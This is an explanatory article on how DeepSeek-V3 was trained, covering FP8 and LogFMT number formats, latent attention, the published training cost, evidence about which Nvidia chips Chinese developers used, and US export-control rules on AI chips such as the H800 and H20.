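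4. The Tensor Cores go on to the next 128 pairs. A sum of 4,096 products takes 32 such rounds.

Undoing the scaling adds little work, because each partial sum covers exactly one tile. The copying would slow the Tensor Cores, but one group of threads can keep them busy while another copies its partial sum. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without much loss of speed.

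DeepSeek used FP8 for the main matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes. It kept 16 or 32 bits for the embedding table, the output layer, the router, normalization, and the attention calculation itself. These parts are sensitive to rounding or need so little computation that higher precision adds little to the total. A small error in the router, for example, can send a token to a different expert. DeepSeek also kept the optimizer's copy of the weights and the accumulated gradients in 32 bits.

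### How DeepSeek tested FP8

DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The other had about 230 billion parameters and was trained on around 0.9 trillion tokens. For both models, the FP8 loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers normal variation between training runs.

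DeepSeek considered thorough comparisons at full scale too expensive. V3's training run was more than ten times as long as either test, so the tests could have missed errors that build up slowly. The run was stable, though, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

A failed experiment shows how much the grouping matters. The backward pass needs some activations and gradients grouped in columns of 128 instead of rows, so the GPU has to convert them. DeepSeek tried to avoid this by using 128×128 blocks in the step that passes gradients back from layer to layer. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on around 300 billion tokens diverged (its training broke down). DeepSeek suspects this happened because some tokens have much larger gradients than others, yet all 128 tokens in a block share one scale.

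DeepSeek has not published how much FP8 sped up V3's training. The speedup was probably well short of double, since FP8 speeds up only the matrix multiplications. If those took half the time in BF16, doubling their speed would make training 1.33 times as fast. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model on RTX 5090 gaming cards, reports a measured speedup of 1.36 times for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The loss was slightly higher than in BF16, equivalent to wasting about 2% of the computing. V3, a much larger sparse model trained on H800s, could have gained more or less.

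FP8 also saves memory, because the GPUs can store many activations in 8 bits until the backward pass. Nvidia's engineers put this saving at about 16 GB per GPU for V3, a fifth of the H800's memory. That helped DeepSeek do without tensor parallelism, so FP8 did help indirectly with the H800's slower NVLink.

### Fewer bits per message

FP8 also reduced the traffic between experts by halving the data in the dispatch. This lost no extra precision, because the experts' first multiplication used FP8 inputs anyway. DeepSeek kept the combine, where precision matters more, in BF16. It treated gradients in the backward pass the same way.

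A round trip therefore takes three bytes per number instead of four, a saving of 25%. If each token went to four nodes, as assumed earlier, each GPU sent about 306 GB over InfiniBand in a training step. Using BF16 in both directions would have raised that to 408 GB. The extra data would have taken another two seconds to send at 50 GB/s, though DualPipe could have hidden some or all of that time. An H100 cluster with the same network would have saved just as much.

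The combine accounts for two-thirds of the remaining traffic, so DeepSeek also tried to shrink it. It developed LogFMT, a format that stores the logarithms of numbers. For each tile of 128 numbers, the GPU finds the smallest and largest logarithm and divides the range between them into equal steps. The 8-bit version has one bit for the sign and 126 steps. A tile gets more precision when its numbers are similar in size, because the steps are smaller. Neighbouring values are about 7.6% apart if the numbers range in size from 0.01 to 100, but about 3.7% apart if they range only from 1 to 100.

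Zhao and colleagues tested LogFMT on dense models with about 7 billion parameters, rounding the output of each layer's branches to simulate the combine step. Training with 8-bit LogFMT was more accurate than with either of the usual FP8 formats, and with 10 bits it was about as accurate as with BF16.

DeepSeek dropped the format. Hopper's Tensor Cores can't calculate with it, so the GPU has to convert every number before sending it and again on arrival. GPUs are slow at logarithms and exponentials, and the conversion takes up too much of the fast storage that each thread needs. Doing the conversion as part of the all-to-all exchange could add 50–100% overhead. A 10-bit combine step sends 37.5% less data than a BF16 one, but if that overhead applies to the shorter transfer, the step would take 94% to 125% as long as with BF16. Zhao and colleagues recommend that chip makers build compression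 into the hardware.

### A smaller cache for inference

Attention computes keys and values for each token. The keys are used to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the values hold the information passed to them. During inference, the GPU stores both in the KV cache. V3 has 128 attention heads, which make separate comparisons in parallel, and ordinary attention would store one key and one value per token for each head.

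With multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in V2, the model stores 512 numbers per token in each layer, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values of all heads. It stores another 64 numbers for the token's position. With two bytes per number and 61 layers, the cache takes up 576 × 2 × 61 bytes, or about 70 KB per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB per token, even though groups of its heads share keys and values.

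The cache for a 128,000-token conversation therefore takes up about 9 GB with V3 and 66 GB with Llama. At the H800's memory speed, reading it for each new token would take about 2.7 milliseconds for V3 and almost 20 for Llama if the whole cache were on one chip. Latent attention's smaller cache makes answers faster and lets each GPU serve more users.

Training has no such cache, so latent attention mainly saves activation memory there.

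V3's multi-token prediction module also speeds up inference by predicting an extra token, which the main model can check in its next pass. Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of these predictions are accepted, making generation 1.8 times as fast, though using the module slightly reduces the total number of tokens a cluster can produce.

### What other developers adopted

Low-precision training has spread furthest. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) calls it standard for language models and credits DeepSeek with the first successful use of block-scaled FP8 in a model of V3's size. Nvidia now recommends DeepSeek's grouping for FP8 training on Hopper chips, and its engineers list MiniMax-M2 and Ling-2.0 among the large models that have used it.

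Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, supports a similar format called MXFP8 in hardware, with a separate scale for every 32 numbers. *Motif 3* (2026) used it for both the experts' arithmetic and the dispatch. Nvidia went further and trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in a 4-bit format from start to finish. In a test, its engineers switched to MXFP8 late in training, which lowered the loss but brought no lasting improvement on other tasks. Nvidia has no export rule to work around in its own training, so its use of low precision is good evidence that the savings don't depend on slow links.

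Sparse experts have also become common in leading open models. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists K2-Horizon, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 among the top models of September 2026. These three use about 6%, 5% and 4% of their parameters for each token, close to V3's 5.5%.

Developers agree less about attention. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 use forms of latent attention, but K2-Horizon keeps the shared keys and values that Llama uses. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an earlier model in the GLM series that uses latent attention to save memory and process long texts faster. In the developers' first tests, latent attention performed worse than shared keys and values, and they had to change their optimizer to close the gap.

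*DeepSeek-V4* keeps V3's sparse experts, extra prediction module, and FP8 dispatch with a BF16 combine, but changes the attention, which now also merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens in groups of four or 128. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache of V3.2, a later version of V3.

### Which techniques answered slow links

Of V3's main techniques, only avoiding tensor parallelism was a direct response to the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth. The other techniques for handling traffic between GPUs mainly helped with InfiniBand.

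| Technique | What it saves | Did slow links motivate it? |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | NVLink traffic within each layer | Yes, at least partly: the H800's NVLink |
| Node-limited routing | Traffic between nodes | Yes: InfiniBand |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for expert traffic | Yes: mainly InfiniBand |
| FP8 dispatch | A quarter of expert traffic | Yes: mainly InfiniBand |
| Recomputing activations | GPU memory | Indirectly: it helped replace tensor parallelism |
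| FP8 arithmetic | Computing time and memory | No |
| Sparse experts | Arithmetic per token | No: they add traffic |
| Latent attention | Cache memory in inference | No |
| Multi-token prediction | Time per generated token | No |

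## What the V3 run cost and which chips it used

In January 2025 DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT on Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day. Much of the attention went to one number, the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. DeepSeek didn't take this number from its accounts. It multiplied the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out:

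| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the maximum text length to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant, took the equivalent of two and a half hours on the full cluster. It was this short partly because V3 learned to reason from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. The total doesn't include the cost of training that model.

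DeepSeek says the total also leaves out earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. One of these tests, the larger comparison of FP8 with BF16, took two runs of around 0.9 trillion tokens each on a model of about 230 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of 155 billion operations per token for a model of this kind. At V3's training speed, the two runs would have taken about 200,000 GPU-hours and cost $400,000, or 7% of the published total. The BF16 run was probably slower than this estimate assumes.

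### Checking the GPU-hours

The number of operations in the run and the GPU time give the average speed of each chip:

- **operations:** 250 billion per token × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.7 × 10²⁴
- **GPU time:** 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 billion seconds
- **speed:** 3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 billion = 386 trillion operations per second

Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion operations per second, or 38.9% of the H800's BF16 peak. They also give a utilization of 43.7%, which counts attention differently. A token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so about half of all possible comparisons between tokens are unnecessary. The lower figure (the "causal" count) leaves these out, and the higher one includes them. Some developers report the higher kind, so published utilization figures can differ by several points for the same work.

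All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that its account is consistent. The account is also plausible, because H800s running at full BF16 speed would need 1.04 million GPU-hours for this many operations, and DeepSeek reports 2.6 times as many. CSIS notes that researchers at American universities have reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers, so the evidence for the savings doesn't come only from DeepSeek.

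The reported GPU-hours leave almost no time for broken hardware and restarts. At the measured speed of about 273 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54.2 days, and 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs is also 54.2 days. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, DeepSeek's cluster would have had about 50. DeepSeek may have lost very little time to each interruption, or it may have counted only productive hours.

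### The comparison with Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with full-speed NVLink and released it five months before V3. Meta reports that the training took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $62 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Operations per token (billions) | 250 | 2,448 |
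| GPU-hours (millions) | 2.66 | 30.84 |
| Operations per second per GPU (trillions) | 386 | 344 |
| Share of BF16 peak | 39% | 35% |

Llama took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours as V3. Nearly all of the difference comes from Llama using 9.8 times as many operations per token. Its slightly larger amount of training text adds 5%, and its lower average speed adds 12%. Meta reports 38–43% utilization while the GPUs were training, which is higher than Llama's average speed implies. This suggests that Meta's total includes hours that DeepSeek's may not.

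V3's 39% in the last row is a share of the BF16 peak, but most of its matrix multiplication ran in the faster FP8, so the row doesn't show that the H800s did as well as the H100s despite their slower links. If the GPU could do everything except attention at its FP8 peak, V3 would need 0.14 milliseconds per token. It took 0.65, so by this stricter measure its utilization was about 22%.

That lower figure isn't a fair measure of the links, because the two runs also differ in the type of model, number format, cluster size and software. Sparse models use any GPU less efficiently than dense ones, and Meta ran eight times as many GPUs, which makes it harder to keep all of them busy. No calculation based on the two runs' totals can separate these effects from the effect of NVLink speed.

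### What the slower links added to the bill

Without a direct test of V3 on H100s, the run's design supports only a rough estimate of how much time the H100's faster NVLink would have saved. It would have saved little or no time in the run as DeepSeek designed it, because V3 used no tensor parallelism and InfiniBand was the bottleneck for its expert traffic.

With H100s, DeepSeek might have chosen a different design, such as one that sent each token to fewer nodes or used tensor parallelism in some layers. The published figures don't show how much faster that version would have been. But even a large slowdown from the H800's slower links would have cost little by industry standards. If the links made pre-training 10% longer, they added about $480,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

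The engineering may have cost more than the lost GPU time. DeepSeek's staff wrote their own training framework, communication kernels and pipeline schedule, and the published total excludes their pay. Much of that work would also have been useful on H100s, so only part of its cost is due to the export rule.

### What DeepSeek spent in total

The rental calculation is also a poor guide to the cost of owning such a cluster. Zhao and colleagues estimate that their network design costs about $4,400 per GPU, using prices from an academic method for comparing networks. At that rate, the network for 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $9 million, more than the published figure for the entire training run.

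DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, began buying chips long before V3. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that the fund had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when China could still import them freely, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many.

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's later purchases comes from SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that covers the chip industry. Citing anonymous industry sources, it put the combined holdings of High-Flyer and DeepSeek at 10,000 A100s and about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips: at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It estimated that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers, not counting buildings or running costs.

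The $1.63 billion is almost 300 times the published cost of V3, but it bought chips that would last for years and that the companies could use for research, trading and serving models to customers. A better comparison is with the 2,048 GPUs in V3's own cluster, which would have cost around $55 million at the roughly $27,000 per GPU implied by SemiAnalysis's figures. Rented out at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the cluster would bring in about $36 million a year if it never stood idle, so that price isn't absurdly low.

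Heim and Huang, two policy analysts, also mentioned 50,000 chips in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, but they described them as a reported cluster of H800s, whereas SemiAnalysis counted only 10,000 H800s. The matching totals suggest that both figures come from one claim that changed as people repeated it. Neither source gives evidence that outsiders can check.

Heim and Huang argue that a large stock of chips may have made the cheap run possible, since DeepSeek needed many experiments to find its efficient methods. They accept the published cost as real and broadly in line with the usual fall in training costs, but point out that it omits staff, data, infrastructure and preliminary work. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CSIS quotes with approval, similarly finds the cost of the final run useful for judging how efficiently a developer trains, but very unhelpful for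 estimating what a model actually cost.

DeepSeek calculated the cost of R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, in the same way. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it put the cost at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 hours at $2 an hour. About 101,000 of those hours went into R1-Zero, an experimental version, 41,000 into R1 itself, and about 5,000 into preparing training examples. The figure excludes the cost of training V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. It also excludes preparatory tests on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s.

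### The suspicion of H100s

CSIS points out that DeepSeek would be confessing to breaking US law if it admitted to having H100s in its data centre, so it would have a reason to lie about them. SemiAnalysis's estimate includes at least 10,000 H100s. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, but the company's later paper contradicts those reports.

A motive to hide the use of H100s isn't evidence that DeepSeek used them. DeepSeek could also have used them legally. Heim and Huang note that it had access to foreign cloud providers, whose services the export rules didn't cover. If DeepSeek rented H100s abroad, it would have had less reason to hide it.

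Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued from V3's design that DeepSeek's account was true. Many of the model's techniques make the most of chips with limited bandwidth between them, and he saw little reason for a company with H100s to use such techniques. CSIS calls this strong evidence that DeepSeek has many H800s and that a model like V3 can be trained on them, but not that DeepSeek uses only H800s.

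The argument is weaker than it looks, because most of these techniques deal with InfiniBand and would also have made sense in an H100 cluster. Even the lack of tensor parallelism isn't decisive, since SK Telecom also trained without it on full-speed chips. Some smaller details point to the H800. For example, DeepSeek's figure of 3.2 experts per node follows from the H800's NVLink speed, and would have been about seven with an H100's. Such details are good evidence that DeepSeek planned the run for H800s, but it could still have added other chips.

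DeepSeek's remark that regulation kept its cluster to just over 2,000 GPUs also fits its account. Zhao and colleagues were describing a single network, so the remark doesn't rule out a stock of 50,000 Hopper chips. The company could have had other clusters for research or for serving customers.

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. Its analysts couldn't confirm the use of 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that DeepSeek's training methods would allow the reported efficiency on that hardware. They warned that it was very difficult to determine from a finished model which chips had trained it, and suggested looking instead at indirect signs such as power consumption, materials and staffing.

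### Traces of the chip in a model's weights

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, showed that a finished model can contain direct evidence of the chip its developer used to create it. His study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, uses only published weights.

Before training starts, software fills the model's matrices with random-looking numbers. PyTorch, the most common program for this, calculates them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The GPU divides the job among many threads. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers and writes them into the matrix at regular intervals. The interval is equal to the number of threads, which for a large matrix is 2,048 per streaming multiprocessor (SM):

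| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The chips in the last two rows are Blackwells. Counting from zero, position 300,000 in a matrix gets the first number of thread 300,000 on a B200. An H800 has too few threads to reach that position in its first round, so the position gets the second number of thread 29,664. With the same seed, the two chips produce the same sequences but put many of the numbers in different places.

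Training changes most weights, but not all of them equally. A model's vocabulary usually includes some reserved tokens that never occur in the training text, and their rows in the embedding table keep almost exactly their original values. Other weights keep a faint correlation with theirs. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, describes how DePue used these traces:

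1. He tried many combinations of seeds and thread counts, and calculated the starting weights that each would have produced.
2. He chose the combination that best matched the traces in the published weights.
3. He tested that combination, without adjusting it, on other weights that he had kept out of the search.
4. For two models, he then generated the starting weights again on real chips.

A search over about six trillion combinations will find some good matches by luck. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best match found by luck would be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The strongest matches for the six models it links to Blackwell are 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above the average.

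The study also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was correct for all of them. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia had said used GB200s in one phase of training. Alone, 24 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The tests on real chips are more convincing. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek's V4-Flash almost perfectly, 445 of them down to the last bit. An H100 couldn't reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

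Earlier research supports the idea behind the method. *SeedPrints*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that the seed gives an untrained model slight biases in its predictions, and that these biases remain detectable throughout training.

### Hopper for V3, Blackwell for V4

V3 matches the Hopper layout with 132 SMs. This agrees with DeepSeek's account and makes it very unlikely that the company created the model on its A100s, which have 108. The match doesn't show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s, because both have 132 SMs and Nvidia's cuts to the H800 wouldn't change the starting weights. The study therefore attributes the use of H800s to DeepSeek's disclosure rather than presenting it as a finding.

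The newer models of four Chinese companies match Blackwell, which requires a US licence for export to China:

| Company | Earlier model matching Hopper | First matching Blackwell | Blackwell type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | B200/B300 for Flash, GB200/GB300 for Pro |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GB200/GB300 |
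| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200/B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200/GB300 |

The sixth model is Kimi K3.1-Pro, which has the same seed as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it. But the latest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on other AI chips, and the study found no trace of Nvidia hardware in that model.

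The V4 result makes it easier to believe that DeepSeek would use restricted chips, but it isn't evidence about V3, which came out 16 months earlier and matches a different generation of chips.

### What the fingerprint can't show

The match identifies the chip that created the starting weights. A developer could create them on one cluster and train the model on another, so Unemployment Labs treats Blackwell training as likely but not proven. Owen notes that TechCrunch, less cautiously, described the models as trained on the restricted chips.

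Several sources told Bloomberg that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on H200s from Alibaba, but an H200 has 132 streaming multiprocessors and K3 matches a chip with 152. Either the sources were wrong about the chip, or Moonshot started the model on Blackwell and did at least some of the training elsewhere.

The only known alternative to Nvidia is AMD's MI300X, which is also restricted from export to China. It can produce the same layouts if an operator limits it to 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash by checking 377 values for which the two companies' chips give slightly different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's results in 363 cases and AMD's in none. He couldn't rule out AMD for the other five models, including V4-Pro, but considers it very unlikely because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this unusual way.

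The weights can't be used to determine where the chips were or who owned them. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems in other countries, and the study doesn't claim that anyone broke the law. The strongest public claim about location comes from an unnamed US official, who told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model, but traces remained in the starting weights.

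The study's estimates of cluster size are much less certain than its identification of the chips. They assume 35% utilization and, for most models, a run of two to three months. On that basis, V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. According to the study, the same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the token count in that calculation also comes from DeepSeek, so the match doesn't independently confirm the cluster's size. Antipov gives about 3,000 for V4-Pro and stresses that DePue himself has little confidence in these numbers.

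DePue published his code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat part of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the evidence strong. But four days after the study appeared, Antipov noted that nobody had independently confirmed all of its conclusions. Neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia appears to have responded publicly to the study. When Reuters asked about the official's claim in February, Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond.

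## The limits on computing power and memory that replaced the link cap

By the time V3 came out in December 2024, Nvidia had been unable to sell H800s in China for more than a year. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had rewritten its definition of a restricted AI chip and dropped the link-speed test. BIS (2023) explained that it had learned of chips not covered by the first rule that had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did cover. That description fits the A800 and H800, though BIS didn't name them.

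### The October 2023 rule

The new version of entry 3A090 tests two properties:

- **total processing performance (TPP):** trillions of operations per second × bits per operation, as before
- **performance density:** TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in nearly all advanced chips, but not the memory packaged beside those dies.

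A data-centre chip needed a licence for China if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips below those thresholds that had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could notify BIS about these chips instead of applying for a licence, and ship them if BIS did not object within 25 days. Gaming cards with a TPP of at least 4,800 also qualified for this procedure, and those with a lower TPP were exempt.

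The table applies the tests to Nvidia's chips, using published die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Needed for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Nothing under 3A090 |
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H100, H800 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| L40 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | Notice to BIS |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Notice to BIS |
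| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Nothing under 3A090 |

The A800 and H800 now got the same result as the chips they were based on, because Nvidia had not reduced their AI computing power. Nvidia could have moved the A800 into the second tier by switching off five SMs, which would have given it a density of 5.8. The H800 would have had to lose 70% of its computing power to reach that tier, and 85% to avoid both tiers.

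The link test survived only in entry 3A991.p, the lower category that doesn't stop ordinary sales to China.

BIS announced the rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 17 November. In a filing that day, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, among others. Nvidia lost most of that notice period for its main products on 23 October, when the government told it that the controls applied immediately to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). That ended shipments of the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The order didn't cover the L40, because its TPP is too low, or the RTX 4090, because it is a gaming card.

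### Why BIS counted die area

If the rule had limited only TPP, Nvidia could have avoided it by cutting the H100's design into quarters and selling four small chips. Each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, under the 4,800 limit, on about 200 square millimetres, and four together could have done as much arithmetic as an H100. BIS gave this workaround as its reason for adding performance density. A quarter of an H100 has the same density as the whole chip, 19.4, so it would still have needed a licence.

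The density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600. A chip with a tenth of an H100's computing power would have a TPP of 1,582, so 3A090 wouldn't cover it however dense it was. But a buyer would need ten of these chips to replace one H100, and data that would otherwise stay on one die would have to travel between them. BIS accepted this gap in the rule, perhaps because connecting so many small chips would be expensive.

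The density limits also make weak chips expensive to build. The highest TPP Nvidia can offer without notifying BIS is just under 2,400. (A higher TPP would require a density below 1.6, and so more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, which is larger than any single die that chip factories can print.) To keep the density of such a chip below 3.2, its die has to be larger than about 750 square millimetres. Nvidia therefore had to use nearly as much silicon as in an H100 to make a chip with 15% of its AI computing power.

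### The H20

Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the limit. SemiAnalysis published details of it on 9 November 2023, before the rule's official start date, and Nvidia sold it in China from 2024. It is close to the reverse of the H800:

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
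| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory speed (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| 16-bit operations per byte read from memory | 295 | 295 | 37 |

The new tests did not cover link speed or memory, so Nvidia left the H20's NVLink at full speed and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100 has. It made the largest cuts to matrix arithmetic, which determines the chip's TPP. The H20 is 85% slower than the H100 at matrix arithmetic but only about a third slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which it performs at 44 trillion operations per second.

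The H20 would also have been legal under the October 2022 rule, because it exceeds only the link limit.

### Why the H20 is slow at training

The earlier tensor-parallelism calculation, for a layer 7,168 wide split over eight GPUs, also applies to the H20. At half its peak speed, an H20 needs 6.2 microseconds of computing per token, compared with 0.92 for an H800. The H20's faster links exchange the results in 0.28 microseconds, compared with 0.63 for the H800. If the GPUs wait for every exchange, the total is 6.5 microseconds for the H20 and 1.55 for the H800, so the H20 takes more than four times as long.

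Better software can't remove this gap, because little waiting time is left for it to fill with computation. DeepSeek's H800s each averaged 386 trillion operations per second while training V3, which is more than an H20's peak rate even for 8-bit operations. If H20s had run at the same share of their peak as the H800s, V3's main training would have taken about 17.8 million GPU-hours instead of 2.66 million. A cluster of 2,048 H20s would have needed almost a year.

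A developer could instead buy more chips. Under the same assumption, about 13,700 H20s could have finished the job in V3's 54 days. Each would have put less strain on the network, since an H20 does about 3,000 operations in the time InfiniBand takes to send a byte, compared with 20,000 for an H800. H20s might therefore spend more of their time on useful work, in which case fewer would be enough. But the developer would still have to pay for, power and maintain thousands of additional GPUs.

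### Why it is fast at generating text

Generating text for a few users at a time depends mainly on memory speed. The H20's memory is 19% faster than the H100's, which is consistent with the roughly 20% lead in inference that the Institute for Progress (IFP) cites from SemiAnalysis.

Whether the H20 is faster than the H100 depends on how many tokens they process at once. With 16-bit weights, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 tokens on the H20 and almost 300 on the H100. The H100 multiplies matrices faster above about 44 tokens, and above 300 it is nearly seven times as fast. The H20 is just as far behind on long prompts, because the chip processes thousands of prompt tokens together.

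Ordinary attention suits the H20 better than V3's latent attention does. With ordinary attention, each additional conversation adds another KV cache to read, so the H20's fast memory continues to help. With latent attention, all 128 heads use the same stored numbers, so the GPU does about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads. An H100 can keep up with that, but an H20 can do only 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. Splitting the heads over eight H20s would reduce the work to about 30 operations per byte on each, but every GPU would then have to read the whole cache.

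### Evidence that companies trained on it

IFP's main example of training on H20s is Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released in 2024. Training it took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as V3 took. IFP cites Tencent's published code, which mentions H20s, and an independent analysis of the training. But the instructions in the code cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job in which a developer adjusts a finished model. The instructions show that Tencent used H20s for some training, but not which chips it used for most of it.

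IFP argues that Tencent probably broke the rule on supercomputers. It calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach the rule's threshold of 200 petaflops at 32 bits, and that a smaller cluster would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large. IFP considers it unlikely that training took that long, since DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months.

As with the similar accusation against DeepSeek, the result depends on counting TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic. If only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic counts, the threshold is about 4,500 H20s, and a cluster of that size could have trained the model in two to five months, so the model would not be evidence of a violation.

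The size of Chinese orders is better evidence. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at IFP's estimate of $12,000 each. To stay below the threshold, they would have had to divide the chips among almost 500 clusters, or about 290 under the more lenient counting method.

### The case against selling the H20

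IFP's broader argument doesn't depend on whether anyone trained a large model from scratch on H20s, because developers increasingly use inference to improve models. They have a model write training text for its successors, or have it attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Reasoning models also produce long chains of text before they answer. A chip that generates text well can therefore speed up the development of new models as well as serve finished ones.

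IFP also argued that Chinese buyers had no equal alternative. It estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and it expected Huawei to have parts for only about a million of them. Since Nvidia could sell everything it made, each H20 used factory capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American customer.

IFP recommended that BIS add memory bandwidth to its tests, or restrict any data-centre chip packaged with the most advanced kind of high-bandwidth memory. BIS had begun to control such memory in December 2024, but only when companies sold it separately, so Chinese buyers could still get 96 GB of it in each H20 they imported.

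### The limit on memory bandwidth

The government had already restricted the H20 when IFP published its argument, but Nvidia had not yet disclosed the restriction. On 9 April 2025 officials told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to an Nvidia filing. As in August 2022, the government set the limit in a notice to the company before any public rule.

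The numbers became known through Intel, which told its Chinese customers what the new limits were. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, citing the Financial Times, lists three thresholds, any one of which was enough to require a licence:

| | Memory (GB/s) | Links (GB/s) | Both together (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
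| V100 | 900 | 332 | 1,232 |
| H800 | 3,350 | 528 | 3,878 |
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 |

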